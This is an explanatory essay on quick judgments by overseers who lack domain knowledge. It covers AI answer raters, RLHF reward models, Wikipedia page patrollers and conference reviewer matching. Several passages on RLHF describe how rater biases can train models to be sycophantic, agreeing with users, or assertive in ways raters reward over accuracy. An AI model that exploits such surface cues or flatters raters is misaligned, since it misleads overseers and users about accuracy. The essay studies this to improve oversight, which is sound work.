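# Fast triage judgments by overseers unfamiliar with a domain

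## What a fast triage judgment is, and what it means to be unfamiliar

People who oversee writing, research or AI output often have only minutes to decide what happens to a piece of work, and often they don't know its subject. Suppose a chatbot company pays a rater to compare two answers to a question about heart medication. The rater has ten minutes and no medical training. Both answers read well, but they disagree about whether two drugs are safe to take together, and the rater must say which is more accurate.

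The rater is an overseer, meaning anyone whose judgment decides whether content or an AI output passes, fails or becomes training material. Wikipedia patrollers, journal reviewers and content moderators are overseers too. The rater makes a triage judgment, a quick first decision before any full examination of the case. An overseer can pass the work, reject it, hold it until there is more time or information, or send it to someone else to decide. Many rating tasks offer fewer options. For example, a rater whose screen shows only "answer 1" and "answer 2" has to pass one and reject the other.

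Routing means deciding which person, group, model or mechanical check judges a case. Escalation means routing a case from a first overseer to a slower or more qualified one, and it is worthwhile when the harm from the mistakes it prevents outweighs the time and resources the second look takes.

### Too little time and too little knowledge

The cardiology rater lacks both time and knowledge. The two problems usually occur together, but a cardiologist with twenty seconds lacks only time, while a layperson with a free afternoon and no reference books lacks only knowledge.

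In 1975 the psychologists Donald Norman and Daniel Bobrow drew a distinction that applies well here, between resource-limited and data-limited tasks. As a recent hearing study, *A Data‐Limit Account of Release From Masking During Speech‐on‐Speech Listening*, restates it, performance on a resource-limited task depends mainly on how much mental effort a person puts in. Performance on a data-limited task depends mainly on the information available, and extra effort is unlikely to improve it. Most real tasks lie in between.

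Navon and Gopher (1977), in *On the Economy of the Human Processing System*, express the idea as a formula, P = f(STP, R). P is performance, R is the resources a person invests, and STP ("subject-task parameters") covers everything about the person and the task that is fixed at the time. Their example is someone counting roosters and hens in a barnyard. The counter can choose how much attention to give the job, but not how good the light is or how well he can tell a rooster from a hen. Those fixed conditions limit how much attention can improve the count, so looking longer won't help someone who has never learned the difference between the two birds.

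An overseer with a search engine can use extra time to learn about the subject as well as to read more carefully. Ten more minutes may be enough to find a published list of drug interactions. They are unlikely to be enough if two respectable sources conflict, or if the right answer depends on the patient's kidney function and the overseer doesn't know that kidneys matter. An unfamiliar domain is therefore best defined relative to the overseer and the time available, as a subject, language or culture in which the overseer could not check the substance of an answer unaided in that time.

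The heart-drug question calls for technical knowledge. Such knowledge is usually written down, specialists agree on much of it, and the rater can tell from the strange vocabulary that they are missing something. A moderator reading a post in another country's dialect lacks cultural or linguistic knowledge and may never notice the gap, because every word can look familiar even when the phrase is a joke between friends in one city and a threat in another. Dictionaries are little help with this, and asking a native speaker one question may help the moderator more than an extra hour would.

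Experiments on doctors suggest that slowing down does little by itself to improve accuracy. In *The etiology of diagnostic errors*, Norman, Sherbino and colleagues (2014; a different Norman) gave second-year residents at three Canadian medical schools 20 cases to diagnose on a computer. They told 96 residents to be as quick as possible without making mistakes, and told the next year's group of 108 to be careful, thorough and reflective. The careful group spent 89 seconds per case and got 45.0% right, compared with 69 seconds and 44.5% for the quick group. Accuracy rose with scores on the national licensing examination, and residents in both groups took longer over the cases they got wrong. The evidence is limited because the groups came from different years and twenty extra seconds allows little reflection. But *Review of the Basics of Cognitive Error in Emergency Medicine* lists other trials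 of slowing down, including one with cases built to provoke biased reasoning, and they found no gain in accuracy either.

Researchers still dispute whether missing knowledge explains most diagnostic errors. According to *Specific Disease Knowledge as Predictor of Susceptibility to Availability Bias*, many researchers blame flawed reasoning, and one investigation of 100 errors attributed only about 3% to gaps in knowledge. Critics reply that biases are hard to identify after the fact, and that the literature may have underestimated the role of missing knowledge. This dispute is about trained doctors, but lay raters clearly lack the relevant knowledge.

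### Two ways to be wrong 20% of the time

A false approval means passing something the overseer should have stopped; many papers call this a "false positive". A false rejection means stopping something the overseer should have passed. Abstention means declining to judge, by skipping the case or marking it "unsure". To count any of these, an evaluator needs gold labels, the answers the evaluation treats as correct. They usually come from experts, who can be wrong.

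In the invented example below, two overseers judge the same 100 answers. By the gold labels, 70 are sound and 30 are faulty.

| | Overseer A | Overseer B |
|---|---|---|
| Sound answers passed | 63 | 49 |
| Faulty answers passed (false approvals) | 16 | 2 |
| Faulty answers rejected | 9 | 23 |
| Sound answers rejected (false rejections) | 2 | 16 |
| Marked "unsure" (abstentions) | 10 | 10 |
| Average stated confidence | 80% | 95% |

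A and B each judged 90 answers and got 18 wrong, so their error rate of 20% gives no reason to choose one over the other. About one in five of the answers that A passed is faulty, compared with one in twenty-five for B, but B also rejected a quarter of the sound answers. Most people would want B to check advice on heart drugs, though A may do less damage on a site that wants to keep volunteers writing.

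An overseer's score also depends on whether they may skip cases. Skipping every hard case inflates the score, but an overseer who isn't allowed to skip has to guess. Engadget's *Google accused of using novices to fact-check Gemini's AI answers* reported that contractors were allegedly told not to skip.

The last row of the table concerns calibration, which is how closely stated confidence matches how often the overseer is right. Both overseers were right 80% of the time, so A's average confidence is accurate and B's is 15 points too high. A proper test would group the judgments by confidence and check each group, since averages can hide errors that cancel. Calibration matters in triage because overseers who decide when to ask for help rely on their own sense of doubt. That sense can be unreliable even among professionals. In *The relationship between time to diagnose and diagnostic accuracy*,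 an experiment with internal medicine residents, the doctors were more confident when they were right but were poorly calibrated overall, and they requested resources about as often for correct diagnoses as for wrong ones.

A and B differ mostly in lean, which researchers can measure separately from ability. Sultan, Tump and colleagues measured both in *Time pressure reduces misinformation discrimination ability but does not alter response bias* (2022), in which 760 Americans each judged 32 news headlines, half of them false. One group had six seconds per headline and the other had no limit. Accuracy was 72.7% without the limit and 69.6% with it. The estimate of how well people told true headlines from false ones fell from 1.44 to 1.17 under the limit, but their lean towards calling headlines false did not credibly change. The time limit therefore produced more mistakes of both kinds. The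 drop was small, but the limit was also mild, since the median response in a pilot without one took 6.9 seconds.

### Judging by surface cues

A surface cue is a feature that is easy to see but only loosely related to quality, such as length, fluency, confidence or the number of references. The cardiology rater cannot tell whether the two drugs interact but can see at once that one answer is longer and cites four studies. Relying on such cues can be reasonable, because people who know a subject often write about it at greater length and with more confidence, so even a weak cue is better than guessing at random. Cues become unreliable when they no longer correlate with quality, or when someone adds them on purpose.

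Wood, Kallgren and Preisler (1985), in *Access to attitude relevant information in memory as a determinant of persuasion*, found that people who could recall little about a topic were more persuaded by long messages than by short ones. People who could recall a moderate amount behaved much like those who could recall a lot, which suggests that people don't need to be experts to resist being persuaded by length alone.

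Lack of time can have the same effect as lack of knowledge. In *Comprehension's Role in Persuasion*, Ratneshwar and Chaiken (1991) showed people a description of a new product and named either an expert or a novice as its inventor. One study varied how long people could look at the description, and another varied how much background knowledge they had. When understanding was low, people relied on the inventor's expertise. Seeing an overseer rely on credentials therefore doesn't show whether the overseer lacks time or knowledge, which have different remedies.

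Those experiments measured persuasion, while *Human Feedback is not Gold Standard* (Hosking, Blunsom and Bartolo, 2023) measured missed errors in AI text. The researchers gave language models hidden instructions to sound authoritative or unsure, asked crowdworkers to mark factual errors, and checked a sample themselves. The crowdworkers missed errors throughout, and missed more in the assertive answers. They also reported more factual errors in hesitant answers than in ordinary ones, although the researchers' own check found fewer, perhaps because hesitant answers were shorter and asserted less. The researchers found fewer factual errors in answers with complex language too, but the crowdworkers' error counts barely moved, so they made no use of a cue that would have helped them. The models are from 2023, so the sizes of these effects may not carry over to current ones.

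### When the ratings train a model

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) trains a model to produce outputs that people rate highly. *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data* (Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk, 2026) describes the usual three stages. Developers first take a language model that has learned from a large body of text and tune it on curated examples of good answers. Raters then compare answers to the same prompt, and developers use their choices to train a second model to score answers. Finally, developers adjust the language model to make its answers score higher, with a penalty that keeps it close to the version from the first stage.

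The scoring model, called the reward model, predicts how people would rate an output they have never seen, so developers don't have to ask a person about every answer during training. It gives each answer y to a prompt x a score r(x, y). The standard formula converts the difference between two scores into the probability that a rater prefers y to another answer y′: σ(r(x, y) − r(x, y′)), where σ(z) = 1/(1 + e^(−z)). Equal scores give a probability of 50%, and a one-point lead gives about 73%. Developers fit the scores to raters' recorded choices. The records typically include which answer the rater preferred but not why, so a preference based on accuracy looks the same as one based on length.

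This is why a shared bias among raters does more harm than random mistakes. Suppose raters who judged only the substance would pick the more accurate of two answers 60% of the time. Random mistakes average out as comparisons accumulate, so the observed share will typically be off by about 5 points with 100 independent comparisons and by about half a point with 10,000. But suppose a common taste for confident wording lowers the accurate answer's share by 15 points, to 45%. Collecting more comparisons then makes things worse, because with 100 the result could still favour either answer, while with 10,000 it will almost certainly favour the less accurate one. Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk make the general version of this argument for raters under stress. They offer stress as a hypothesis and have not measured its effect, but the argument about averaging holds for any persistent bias, including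 one towards surface cues.

Balancing the topics in the data does not necessarily help. *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (2026) analyses raters who, other things being equal, prefer answers that endorse the view in the user's prompt. Because these raters reward agreement with people on both sides of an issue, their preferences do not cancel out, and the reward model can learn that agreement itself is good. The last stage of training then pushes the language model towards answers that the reward model scores highly. Hosking and colleagues saw a possible sign of this in Llama 2, which was trained with RLHF. Its answers sounded more assertive than those of the other models at the same level of rated quality, though Hosking and colleagues called the evidence preliminary.

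Real rating data show errors that lean one way. *Position: RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* (Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues, 2026) examines a dataset in which people rated how harmful prompts were from 0 to 100. One person gave 100 to a request for steps to override a reactor's boron controls and 0 to a reworded request for much the same thing. Less consistent raters also gave lower harm ratings, by about 13 points on average, and removing the most inconsistent raters changed the majority verdict on 18.6% of prompts. The scale may explain part of the link between inconsistency and lower ratings, since someone who rates nearly everything close to 100 has little room to be inconsistent. Ghafouri and colleagues also point out that a rater who always takes "helpful" to mean "informative" will pass a consistency check while answering a different question from the one the designers meant.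 They accept that ordinary ratings work reasonably well where one answer is clearly better and raters can see it.

Scalable oversight methods are meant to let people supervise AI systems on work they could not reliably check unaided. In the cardiology case, a second model might identify the one claim on which the two answers differ and show it beside the relevant passage of a prescribing guideline. The rater would then have to compare two sentences, which requires much less knowledge of pharmacology. If the second model only adds a fluent paragraph in favour of one answer, the rater has another surface cue but is no closer to knowing whether the drugs interact.

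## Wikipedia patrollers, who may skip pages they do not understand

On English Wikipedia, volunteers called new page patrollers check articles that other people have written. A patroller who doesn't understand a page can skip it, and the page then waits for another patroller. Contractors rating Google's Gemini allegedly lost the option to skip.

### How patrollers screen a new article

A new article enters a list called the New Pages Feed as soon as its author saves it. Some experienced authors have a permission that exempts their articles from review. Only administrators and volunteers with a reviewer's permission can mark a page as reviewed. Kudpung, a former coordinator of the patrol, writes in *NPP* (2018) that the reviewer's permission dates from October 2016. Before that, any registered user could approve a page.

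In 2024, Wikipedia's new pages patrol gave its members a five-step guide. The patroller looks at the software's automatic warnings, looks through the page's editing history, reads the article, checks at least a few of its sources, and then decides what to do, though this last step is optional. Patrollers should act immediately on attack pages, copied text and vandalism, but otherwise give the author at least an hour before trying to remove the page.

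| Patroller's choice | What happens next |
|---|---|
| Mark as reviewed | The article stays, and search engines may list it |
| Add a tag | The article stays, with a notice about a fault such as missing sources |
| Move to draft | The page leaves the encyclopedia so that its author can improve it |
| Propose deletion | An administrator deletes the page after a week unless someone objects |
| Open a deletion discussion | Editors argue for a week or more, and an administrator carries out the result |
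| Request speedy deletion | An administrator deletes the page or refuses, without a discussion |
| Skip | The page stays in the queue |

Patrollers can pass an article that is fit to keep even if it isn't good. The main test is notability, which roughly means that reliable, independent sources have written about the topic at some length. A patroller can often pass a page on a mathematical theorem without following the proof, if they can tell that the cited books exist and discuss the theorem. This is harder when the books are in Thai, or when Wikipedia has elaborate notability rules for the field. The guide advises patrollers to leave fields with such rules to colleagues who know them.

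Passing a page takes one click, but rejecting it can take much longer because a patroller should search for sources the author missed before opening a deletion discussion. MB and Novem Linguae (2022), then the patrol's lead coordinators, add that passing a page is mostly a silent action, while trying to delete one can cause stress and agitation. A patroller with doubts about a page will therefore find it easier to approve or skip it than to reject it.

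In 2023 the Wikimedia Foundation, the non-profit that hosts Wikipedia, interviewed patrollers to learn how they used the reviewing software and which bugs most disrupted their work (Walton and Novem Linguae, *New Page Patrol receives a much-needed software upgrade*, 2024). The Foundation used the interviews to plan software repairs, not to measure how often patrollers skip pages or whether skipping makes their remaining decisions more accurate.

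Patrollers disagree about how deeply to investigate a page. According to the patrol's guide, many regard notability as the core of the job, while others argue that researching it creates backlogs and that patrollers should concentrate on faults that are easier to see. Patrollers can check for some faults quickly. For example, a large block of finished text added in one edit may be copied, which a patroller can check with a copy detector. No similar tool can determine whether a subject is notable. A neat article about an obscure company might have twenty references that all repeat its press releases, and a patroller would have to open them to notice.

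### Deleting pages without a discussion

Speedy deletion is the fastest way to remove a page. Under Wikipedia's criteria for speedy deletion, anyone may request it, but only an administrator can carry it out. An administrator can also act alone.

In *Participation in Wikipedia's Article Deletion Processes* (2011), Geiger and Ford collected the records of every article deleted from English Wikipedia between June 2007 and July 2011. Administrators usually note which criterion they applied, so the researchers could count the reasons automatically. Of 2,244,952 deletions, 1,339,449 (59.7%) were speedy deletions. The most common reason for speedy deletion was "no indication of importance", which accounted for 497,397 pages (37.1%), followed by advertising (7.6%), nonsense (6.6%) and vandalism (5.1%).

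Geiger and Ford conclude that the vast majority of these pages were not spam, vandalism or nonsense, which fits the figures. But they go too far in describing the pages as ones that "could be considered encyclopedic", because the rest of the count includes attack pages, copyright violations, test pages, broken redirects and pages whose own authors asked for deletion. It is also impossible to tell from the figures how many deletions were mistakes, because an administrator's stated reason does not establish that the deletion was correct. Someone would have to research a sample of the deleted topics to find out.

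The "no indication of importance" rule is easier for an unfamiliar overseer to apply than a full notability test, because it concerns the text and not the topic. Any credible claim of significance protects the page from deletion on this ground, so the overseer needn't know whether a chemist is important, only whether the article gives a plausible reason to think so. But an author who doesn't know the rule may leave that reason out. The author could add it later, but even in the slower deletion discussions, which give authors at least a week to respond, Geiger and Ford found that only 17.6% of them took part. On average, 95.8% of participants had joined such a discussion before.

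In August 2025 editors added a speedy-deletion criterion for AI-written pages that no human had reviewed. Slashdot's *Wikipedia Editors Adopt 'Speedy Deletion' Policy for AI Slop Articles* summarises a 404 Media report of the same title. The qualifying signs it lists include leftover chatbot phrases such as "Here is your Wikipedia article on", citations to papers that don't exist, and citations to unrelated work, such as beetle research in a computer science article. A patroller can check all of these with little knowledge of the subject. Although they are surface cues, they are closely tied to the lack of human review, since an author who had read the page carefully would probably have removed them.

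Most signs of AI writing are weaker evidence than fake references or leftover chatbot phrases. Wikipedia's page on signs of AI writing warns that features such as excessive bold type are only hints of deeper problems, and that removing them could make those problems harder to detect. Even when an AI-written article has real references and no leftover phrases, someone still needs to compare its claims with its sources.

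In March 2026, Wikipedia editors banned most use of language models to write articles, and by June they had rules for removing an author's past work in bulk. Under Wikipedia's guideline on presumptive removal of AI-generated content, editors may undo a series of changes without reviewing each one if the author has a history of AI use and the changes fit the timing and pattern of edits that were very likely AI-generated. The author must also be inactive, blocked for AI use or willing to have the work cleaned up, unless other editors have agreed to the removal. Pages written almost entirely by the author can be deleted after five days' notice, once an uninvolved administrator has checked that the conditions apply. Anyone may restore the material after checking all of it against its sources.

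The guideline helps an overseer who can't judge the subject, because the decision depends on who wrote the material and when. But it also removes accurate changes along with inaccurate ones unless someone volunteers to check them. It therefore works best where unchecked errors are common and accurate material is easy to replace.

### The draft on Donna Strickland

Since 2018 new users have been unable to publish articles directly, but they can submit drafts. A volunteer accepts each draft, declines it with an invitation to improve it, or rejects it for good. On 23 May 2018 a volunteer with the username Bradv declined a draft about Donna Strickland, a physicist at the University of Waterloo in Canada. On 2 October Strickland won a share of the Nobel Prize in Physics, and the decision became international news. Newspapers cited the declined draft as evidence of bias against women.

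In *Strickland incident*, Bradv (2018) wrote that the draft he saw presented Strickland as an associate professor who had co-invented chirped pulse amplification, a way of producing very intense laser pulses. It also mentioned three awards and a fellowship of The Optical Society, a scholarly association. Its three sources were a 1985 paper by Strickland and a colleague, a biography on the society's website and a profile on her university's website. Strickland had co-written the first and had close ties to the publishers of the other two.

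Wikipedia has a separate notability guideline for academics, and one way to meet it is to be a fellow of a major scholarly society that reserves the title as a highly selective honour. Bradv thought Strickland might qualify, but the fellowship claim had no direct citation, and its only support came from the society itself. He applied a more general rule that evidence of notability must come from independent sources. The draft also lacked the inline citations that reviewers require in articles about living people.

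Several senior administrators told Bradv he was wrong, arguing that he should have known the society was a reliable source and that the guideline for academics doesn't require independent sources. Bradv replied that the general notability rules require them for every article. The two sets of rules conflicted, or at least experienced editors read them differently, so even a panel of experts on Wikipedia policy might not have agreed on a gold label for this draft.

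The state of the draft is enough to explain why it was declined. A laser physicist who applied Bradv's reading of the rules to the same three sources would have declined it too. Subject knowledge could still have helped, because a physicist would probably have recognised the 1985 paper as important, guessed that a search would turn up independent coverage, and had a better idea of how selective the fellowship was. Bradv regretted not spending a few extra minutes on a search, but reviewers didn't have to search before declining, and about 4,000 drafts were waiting. He wrote his account in his own defence after heavy criticism, so it is better evidence about the draft than about how much his unfamiliarity with optics mattered.

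Much of the defence is persuasive. Bradv could not have foreseen the prize, and he treated the draft as reviewers had treated many other biographies with similar sources. Declining the draft was meant to hold it until someone improved it, but the author never returned and nobody else worked on it, so in practice it was rejected.

Other laureates besides Strickland also had no article when their prizes were announced. Bradv cites another editor's count that this was true of more than a third of all laureates since 2001. The Signpost's *What Donna Strickland can teach us about the media and ourselves* (2018) gives a lower count, 12 of 91 science laureates since 2007, but it covers different years and prizes.

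Neither count shows whether reviewers treat women's biographies more harshly. Finding out would require comparing decisions on men and women with similar achievements and sources, and checking for bias by region or language would require similar comparisons. Geiger and Ford's figures don't allow these comparisons because they group deletions by reason, not by the subject's gender or country. Volunteers in WikiProject Women in Red keep a list of declined drafts about women, which lets other editors find and improve them.

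### The pages that everyone skips

A small group does most of the patrolling. Kudpung reported in 2018 that fewer than 10% of reviewers did 90% of the work. In 2022, MB and Novem Linguae counted over 700 reviewers, of whom about 100 were moderately active and about 25 did most of the reviews. One person reviewed 28,302 articles that year, about 78 a day, according to a patrol newsletter posted on Wikipedia's *User talk:Wugapodes*. By May 2024 there were 809 reviewers, not counting administrators, but the number of active patrollers had not necessarily grown.

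The queue therefore depends heavily on a few people. It rose to nearly 16,000 articles after a handful of busy reviewers left. The patrol's coordinators reported in *New pages patrol/Newsletter* that a drive in October 2022 cut it from 9,700 to zero, but that it was back to 11,300 by September 2023. More recent counts cover single subjects. For example, Wikipedia's *User:SDZeroBot/NPP sorting/STEM* (2026) listed 603 unreviewed articles on science and technology on 25 March 2026.

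With so few active patrollers, there may be none who reads a given language or knows a given branch of mathematics. When patrollers skip pages they don't understand, hard pages become a larger share of the queue. Suppose 950 easy pages and 50 hard ones arrive, and a patroller who opens a page has a 50% chance of dealing with it if it is easy and a 2% chance if it is hard. After five patrollers have independently looked at each page that remains, about 30 easy pages (950 × 0.5⁵) and 45 hard ones (50 × 0.98⁵) are left. The hard pages were 5% of the arrivals but are now 60% of the queue. If none of the patrollers reads the language of a page's sources, the chance that any of them will deal with it may be close to zero, however many look.

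Early instructions, in *New pages patrol/patrolled pages*, told unsure patrollers to leave a page unmarked because another editor would review it later. But Kudpung recalls that in 2007 unreviewed pages dropped out of the process after 30 days and stayed in the encyclopedia, so a page that everyone skipped was in effect approved. Pages now stay in the queue longer, and search engines are not supposed to list them before review, although the patrol's guide warns that the oldest may be listed anyway. After 90 days, patrollers should no longer move an article to draft, so they have to fix a weak page themselves, leave it up with a tag or try to have it removed.

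A page's age doesn't reliably show whether patrollers found it difficult. The science and technology list of March 2026 included a page on a theorem about convex sets, created in December 2025, but also one on a brickworks in Sydney, created in July 2025. The creation date can also mislead because an old page may have only recently become a full article.

Better evidence comes from the drafts that new users submit. In *How has the reviewer workload at English Wikipedia's Articles for Creation process*, Samwalton9-WMF (2025), a Wikimedia Foundation employee, found that the share of reviews ending in acceptance rose from about 16% to about 31% during a drive to clear the backlog in November 2023. Reviewers thought this was probably because volunteers were more enthusiastic about long or complex drafts during drives, including good ones that had been waiting for a while. If they are right, reviewers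 who skip such drafts at other times delay good work on difficult subjects. But the drive was not an experiment, and reviewers keen to clear the queue may also have been more lenient.

Samwalton9-WMF also checked whether poor AI-written drafts had surged in 2025. Monthly submissions were about 23% higher than before, but acceptances rose by about as much as refusals. The analysis probably understates the problem because it leaves out drafts that administrators deleted without a formal review, as often happens to entirely AI-generated ones. More submissions also mean more work for the same volunteers, who can be choosier about what they take on.

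Sorting pages by topic should help patrollers find the ones they can judge. A bot now does this every day, and the patrol's newsletter has recommended another tool, NPP Browser, for the same purpose. Messages from 2020 on Wikipedia's *User talk:SDZeroBot* show that the bot was already sorting old drafts before the 2023 interviews, using topic predictions from ORES, a Wikimedia service, and that its lists went out of date when ORES failed. Walton and Novem Linguae explain that, in the software upgrade that accompanied the interviews, Foundation engineers and volunteer developers worked together mainly to replace outdated code, and one of the volunteers updated the feed's appearance.

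Free skipping takes almost no effort to run as a form of routing, and it spares volunteers from guessing about subjects they know they can't judge. But it depends on patrollers noticing what they don't know. Someone who confidently misreads a foreign source has no reason to skip the page. Bradv didn't skip the Strickland draft either, perhaps because the decision seemed to be about sources rather than physics.

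The other weakness is that a patroller who skips a page doesn't have to pass it to anyone or explain what knowledge it needs. Patrollers can tag a topic's notability as uncertain, but the tag doesn't make anyone responsible for the page. Academic conferences, by contrast, use software to assign papers to reviewers. On 26 April 2026, the first entry in Wikipedia's *User:SDZeroBot/NPP sorting/Culture/Linguistics* (2026) was an article about traces of older languages in the Munda languages of India. The article was almost ten months old and still waiting for a patroller, even though the bot had sorted it correctly.

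## Conference reviewers matched to papers outside their field

Large machine-learning conferences use software to assign each reviewer a handful of papers. Unlike Wikipedia patrollers, who choose from a queue, reviewers can't simply skip a paper outside their field. They have weeks rather than minutes, but must split that time among their papers. The decisions matter to careers because computer scientists often value conference papers as highly as journal articles.

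The conferences have grown quickly. The International Conference on Machine Learning (ICML) received 6,538 papers in 2023 and 24,661 in 2026, when it had 17,886 reviewers (Kim, Deng and colleagues, 2026, *Use and Effects of LLMs in Peer Review*). The Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence received nearly 29,000 papers for its 2026 conference, about twice as many as the year before, and tripled its programme committee to 28,000 people (Verma, 2026, *Can AI Help Fix Peer Review Instead of Breaking It?*).

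NeurIPS, another of the largest conferences, had 21,575 papers and 20,518 reviewers in 2025. Its chairs acknowledge in *Reflections on the 2025 Review Process from the Program Committee Chairs* (2025) that the existing reviewers may not be qualified to review some of the newer topics. They add that even experienced reviewers may struggle where a community of experts is still forming.

### How software picks the reviewers

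ICML 2026 had more than 400 million possible pairs of paper and reviewer, far too many to compare by hand. Software therefore gives each pair a similarity score, an estimate of how well the reviewer's expertise fits the paper, usually by comparing the submission's text with the reviewer's past publications. The widely used Toronto Paper Matching System (TPMS) looks for shared words and gives more weight to rare ones. Newer programs turn each paper into a list of numbers, so that papers on related subjects have similar lists.

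Reviewers can correct these estimates by bidding, which means reading abstracts and marking the papers they would like to review. *A Novice-Reviewer Experiment to Address Scarcity of Qualified Reviewers in Large Conferences* (Stelmakh, Shah and colleagues, 2020) reports that ICML's organisers asked reviewers in 2020 to bid for at least 30 to 40 of about 5,000 papers. But bidding lets friends arrange to review each other's work, and NeurIPS warns in its 2026 handbook that a small number of reviewers have bid deceptively in past years. For this reason, the 2025 chairs had already relied less on bids and more on automatic matching, though they thought this change had probably introduced different kinds of noise.

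The software then chooses an assignment for the whole conference. A common objective is to make the total of the scores as large as possible:

maximise Σₚ Σᵣ s(p, r) · x(p, r)

Here s(p, r) is the score for paper p and reviewer r, including any adjustment for bids, and x(p, r) is 1 if the reviewer gets the paper and 0 if not. Every paper must get a set number of reviewers, and each reviewer has a maximum number of papers. At ICML 2020 each paper got three reviewers from the main pool, and no reviewer got more than six papers in the automatic assignment. Area chairs, the senior researchers who each oversee a batch of papers, could then change the assignments.

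A set of reviewer assignments can have a high total match score and still include a bad match. In the invented example below, three papers need one reviewer each, and each reviewer can take one paper.

| | Reviewer 1, who studies object recognition | Reviewer 2, who studies image captions | Reviewer 3, who studies speech |
|---|---|---|---|
| Paper A, on recognising objects | 0.9 | 0.6 | 0.1 |
| Paper B, on translation | 0.1 | 0.9 | 0.6 |
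| Paper C, on reading heart scans | 0.6 | 0.1 | 0.1 |

The software reaches the highest possible total, 1.9, by giving paper A to reviewer 1, paper B to reviewer 2 and the paper on heart scans to reviewer 3, the speech researcher, whose score for it is 0.1. If reviewer 1 took the heart scans instead, reviewer 2 could take paper A and reviewer 3 could take paper B. Every match would then score 0.6, for a total of 1.8. Most organisers would probably accept that small loss, but software that only maximises the total will still produce the first assignment.

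Stelmakh, Wieting and colleagues (2023) point out in *A Gold Standard Dataset for the Reviewer Assignment Problem* that real conferences face the same risk. Maximising total match quality can leave some papers with only irrelevant reviewers even when a more balanced assignment exists. Several research groups have written algorithms that spread good matches more evenly, and ICML 2020 used a fairness constraint of this kind. Some papers lose their best reviewer as a result, and a constraint can't help if nobody in the pool knows the subject.

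Reviewers can sometimes catch a bad match themselves. NeurIPS tells reviewers for its 2026 Evaluations and Datasets track to check that their assigned papers fall within their expertise, and to say so if they don't feel qualified. The organisers then know which paper needs a different reviewer, which they wouldn't if the reviewer skipped it without telling them.

### How often the scores are wrong

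Stelmakh, Wieting and colleagues tested the scoring programs against self-ratings of expertise from 58 computer scientists. Each scientist named papers by other people that they had read in the past year and rated how qualified they were to review each one. The scale ran from 1 ("I am not qualified to review this paper") to 5 (able to evaluate every aspect), in steps of 0.25. The scientists gave 477 ratings of 463 papers. Ratings made after reading a paper should be more accurate than bids, which reviewers base on an abstract and on what they feel like reading.

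The researchers then took pairs of papers that the same person had rated and checked whether each program gave the higher score to the paper that person knew more about. In the 261 easy pairs, the person had rated one paper at least 4 and the other at most 2. In the 417 hard pairs, the ratings were different but both at least 4. Random guessing would get half the pairs wrong.

| Program | Easy pairs ranked wrongly | Hard pairs ranked wrongly |
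|---|---|---|
| TPMS, titles and abstracts | 20% | 38% |
| TPMS, full texts | 16% | 36% |
| ELMo | 30% | 43% |
| SPECTER | 15% | 43% |
| SPECTER+MFR | 12% | 40% |
| ACL's program | 22% | 38% |

Errors on easy pairs are more worrying because they confuse a paper someone can review well with one they can't. SPECTER+MFR did best on these pairs but still got about one in eight wrong. The older word-matching program did about as well once it could use full texts, and the sample is too small to tell which is better.

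These percentages don't measure how often conferences send papers to the wrong reviewer. The researchers had asked for some examples that might fool a program, such as a paper on how information spreads through social networks, which a program might match to a specialist in information theory. About 40% of the participants worked at one university, Carnegie Mellon. A conference also has thousands of reviewers, so it can often find one with a very high score. But choosing the highest scores favours pairs that the program has overrated, especially for papers on unusual subjects, where few reviewers are suitable.

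Language models have not solved the problem. Yang, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *MERIT*, asked models whether a given researcher was suited to review a given paper. When asked directly, Qwen3.5-Plus approved 96% of the suitable reviewers, but about half of the people it approved were unsuitable. Its accuracy was 59%. The published figures imply that about 42% of the pairs were suitable, so rejecting everyone would have been about 58% accurate.

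Yang and colleagues think that general-purpose models match reviewers to papers by shared topic, regardless of which expertise matters most. For example, if a paper tests a new training algorithm on a standard benchmark, a specialist in that benchmark shares a topic with the paper but may be unable to judge the algorithm. The researchers therefore trained a small model to list the kinds of expertise a paper needs and look for evidence of each in the reviewer's publications. Its accuracy was 72%, but 38% of the reviewers it approved were unsuitable.

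### When two committees judge the same papers

Conference organizers rarely know whether a decision was right, but they can check whether other reviewers would have made the same one. In 2014 the chairs of NeurIPS, Corinna Cortes and Neil Lawrence, sent about a tenth of the submissions to two separate committees. They split the reviewers at random but the area chairs by hand, so that both committees covered the full range of subjects. In *Inconsistency in Conference Peer Review*, Cortes and Lawrence (2021) report that the committees disagreed on 43 of the 166 papers that completed the process, or 25.9%. Each committee accepted only about half of the papers the other accepted.

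NeurIPS repeated the experiment in 2021 with 882 papers. The committees disagreed on 203 of them, or 23.0%, as NeurIPS (2021) reported soon afterwards. Committees that accepted the same numbers of papers at random would have disagreed on about 35%, so the real ones did better than chance, but not by a wide margin. About half of the accepted papers would again have changed if the process had been rerun, according to Beygelzimer and colleagues (2023), in *Has the Machine Learning Review Process Become More Arbitrary as the Field Has Grown?*

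Neither experiment can show that the committees disagreed because some reviewers didn't know the subject. The chairs divided the reviewers at random, so both committees should have had a similar mix of well-matched and badly matched people. Two specialists can also disagree about whether a correct result is interesting. To isolate the effect of unfamiliarity, a conference would have to deliberately send the same paper to both kinds of reviewer and compare their judgments with a gold label, such as a list of known errors.

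After the 2021 experiment, the organisers asked senior committee members about the papers the committees had split on. NeurIPS reports that in 48% of the multiple-choice answers, the respondent called the paper borderline and saw no real disagreement. In 45% they stood by their own committee, and in 7% they thought the other committee was right. In some cases, one committee had found a serious problem that the other had missed, such as an incorrect proof or very similar earlier work. Unfamiliarity could well explain such a miss, but so could haste. The organisers received comments on only 99 of the 203 papers, so we can't tell from the survey how common each cause was.

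Cortes and Lawrence also tried to measure how much of the 2014 disagreement came from individual opinion. They treated each score as a sum of three parts:

score = quality of the paper + reviewer's general leniency + reviewer's opinion of this paper

Cortes and Lawrence's model splits each score into the paper's quality (defined as what its reviewers agree on), the reviewer's leniency, and the reviewer's individual opinion of the paper. The estimated variances of these parts were 1.28, 0.24 and 1.27, respectively. After correcting for leniency, about half of the variation in scores therefore came from opinions that a paper's other reviewers didn't share. Cortes and Lawrence note that those opinions may reflect differences in expertise or in perspective, which their model does not separate.

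Reviewers can also agree without being accurate. Cortes and Lawrence imagine two committees that agree because both base acceptance on how many references the papers include. Overseers who don't know a subject might likewise rely on the same surface cue, so they could even agree more than overseers who know it.

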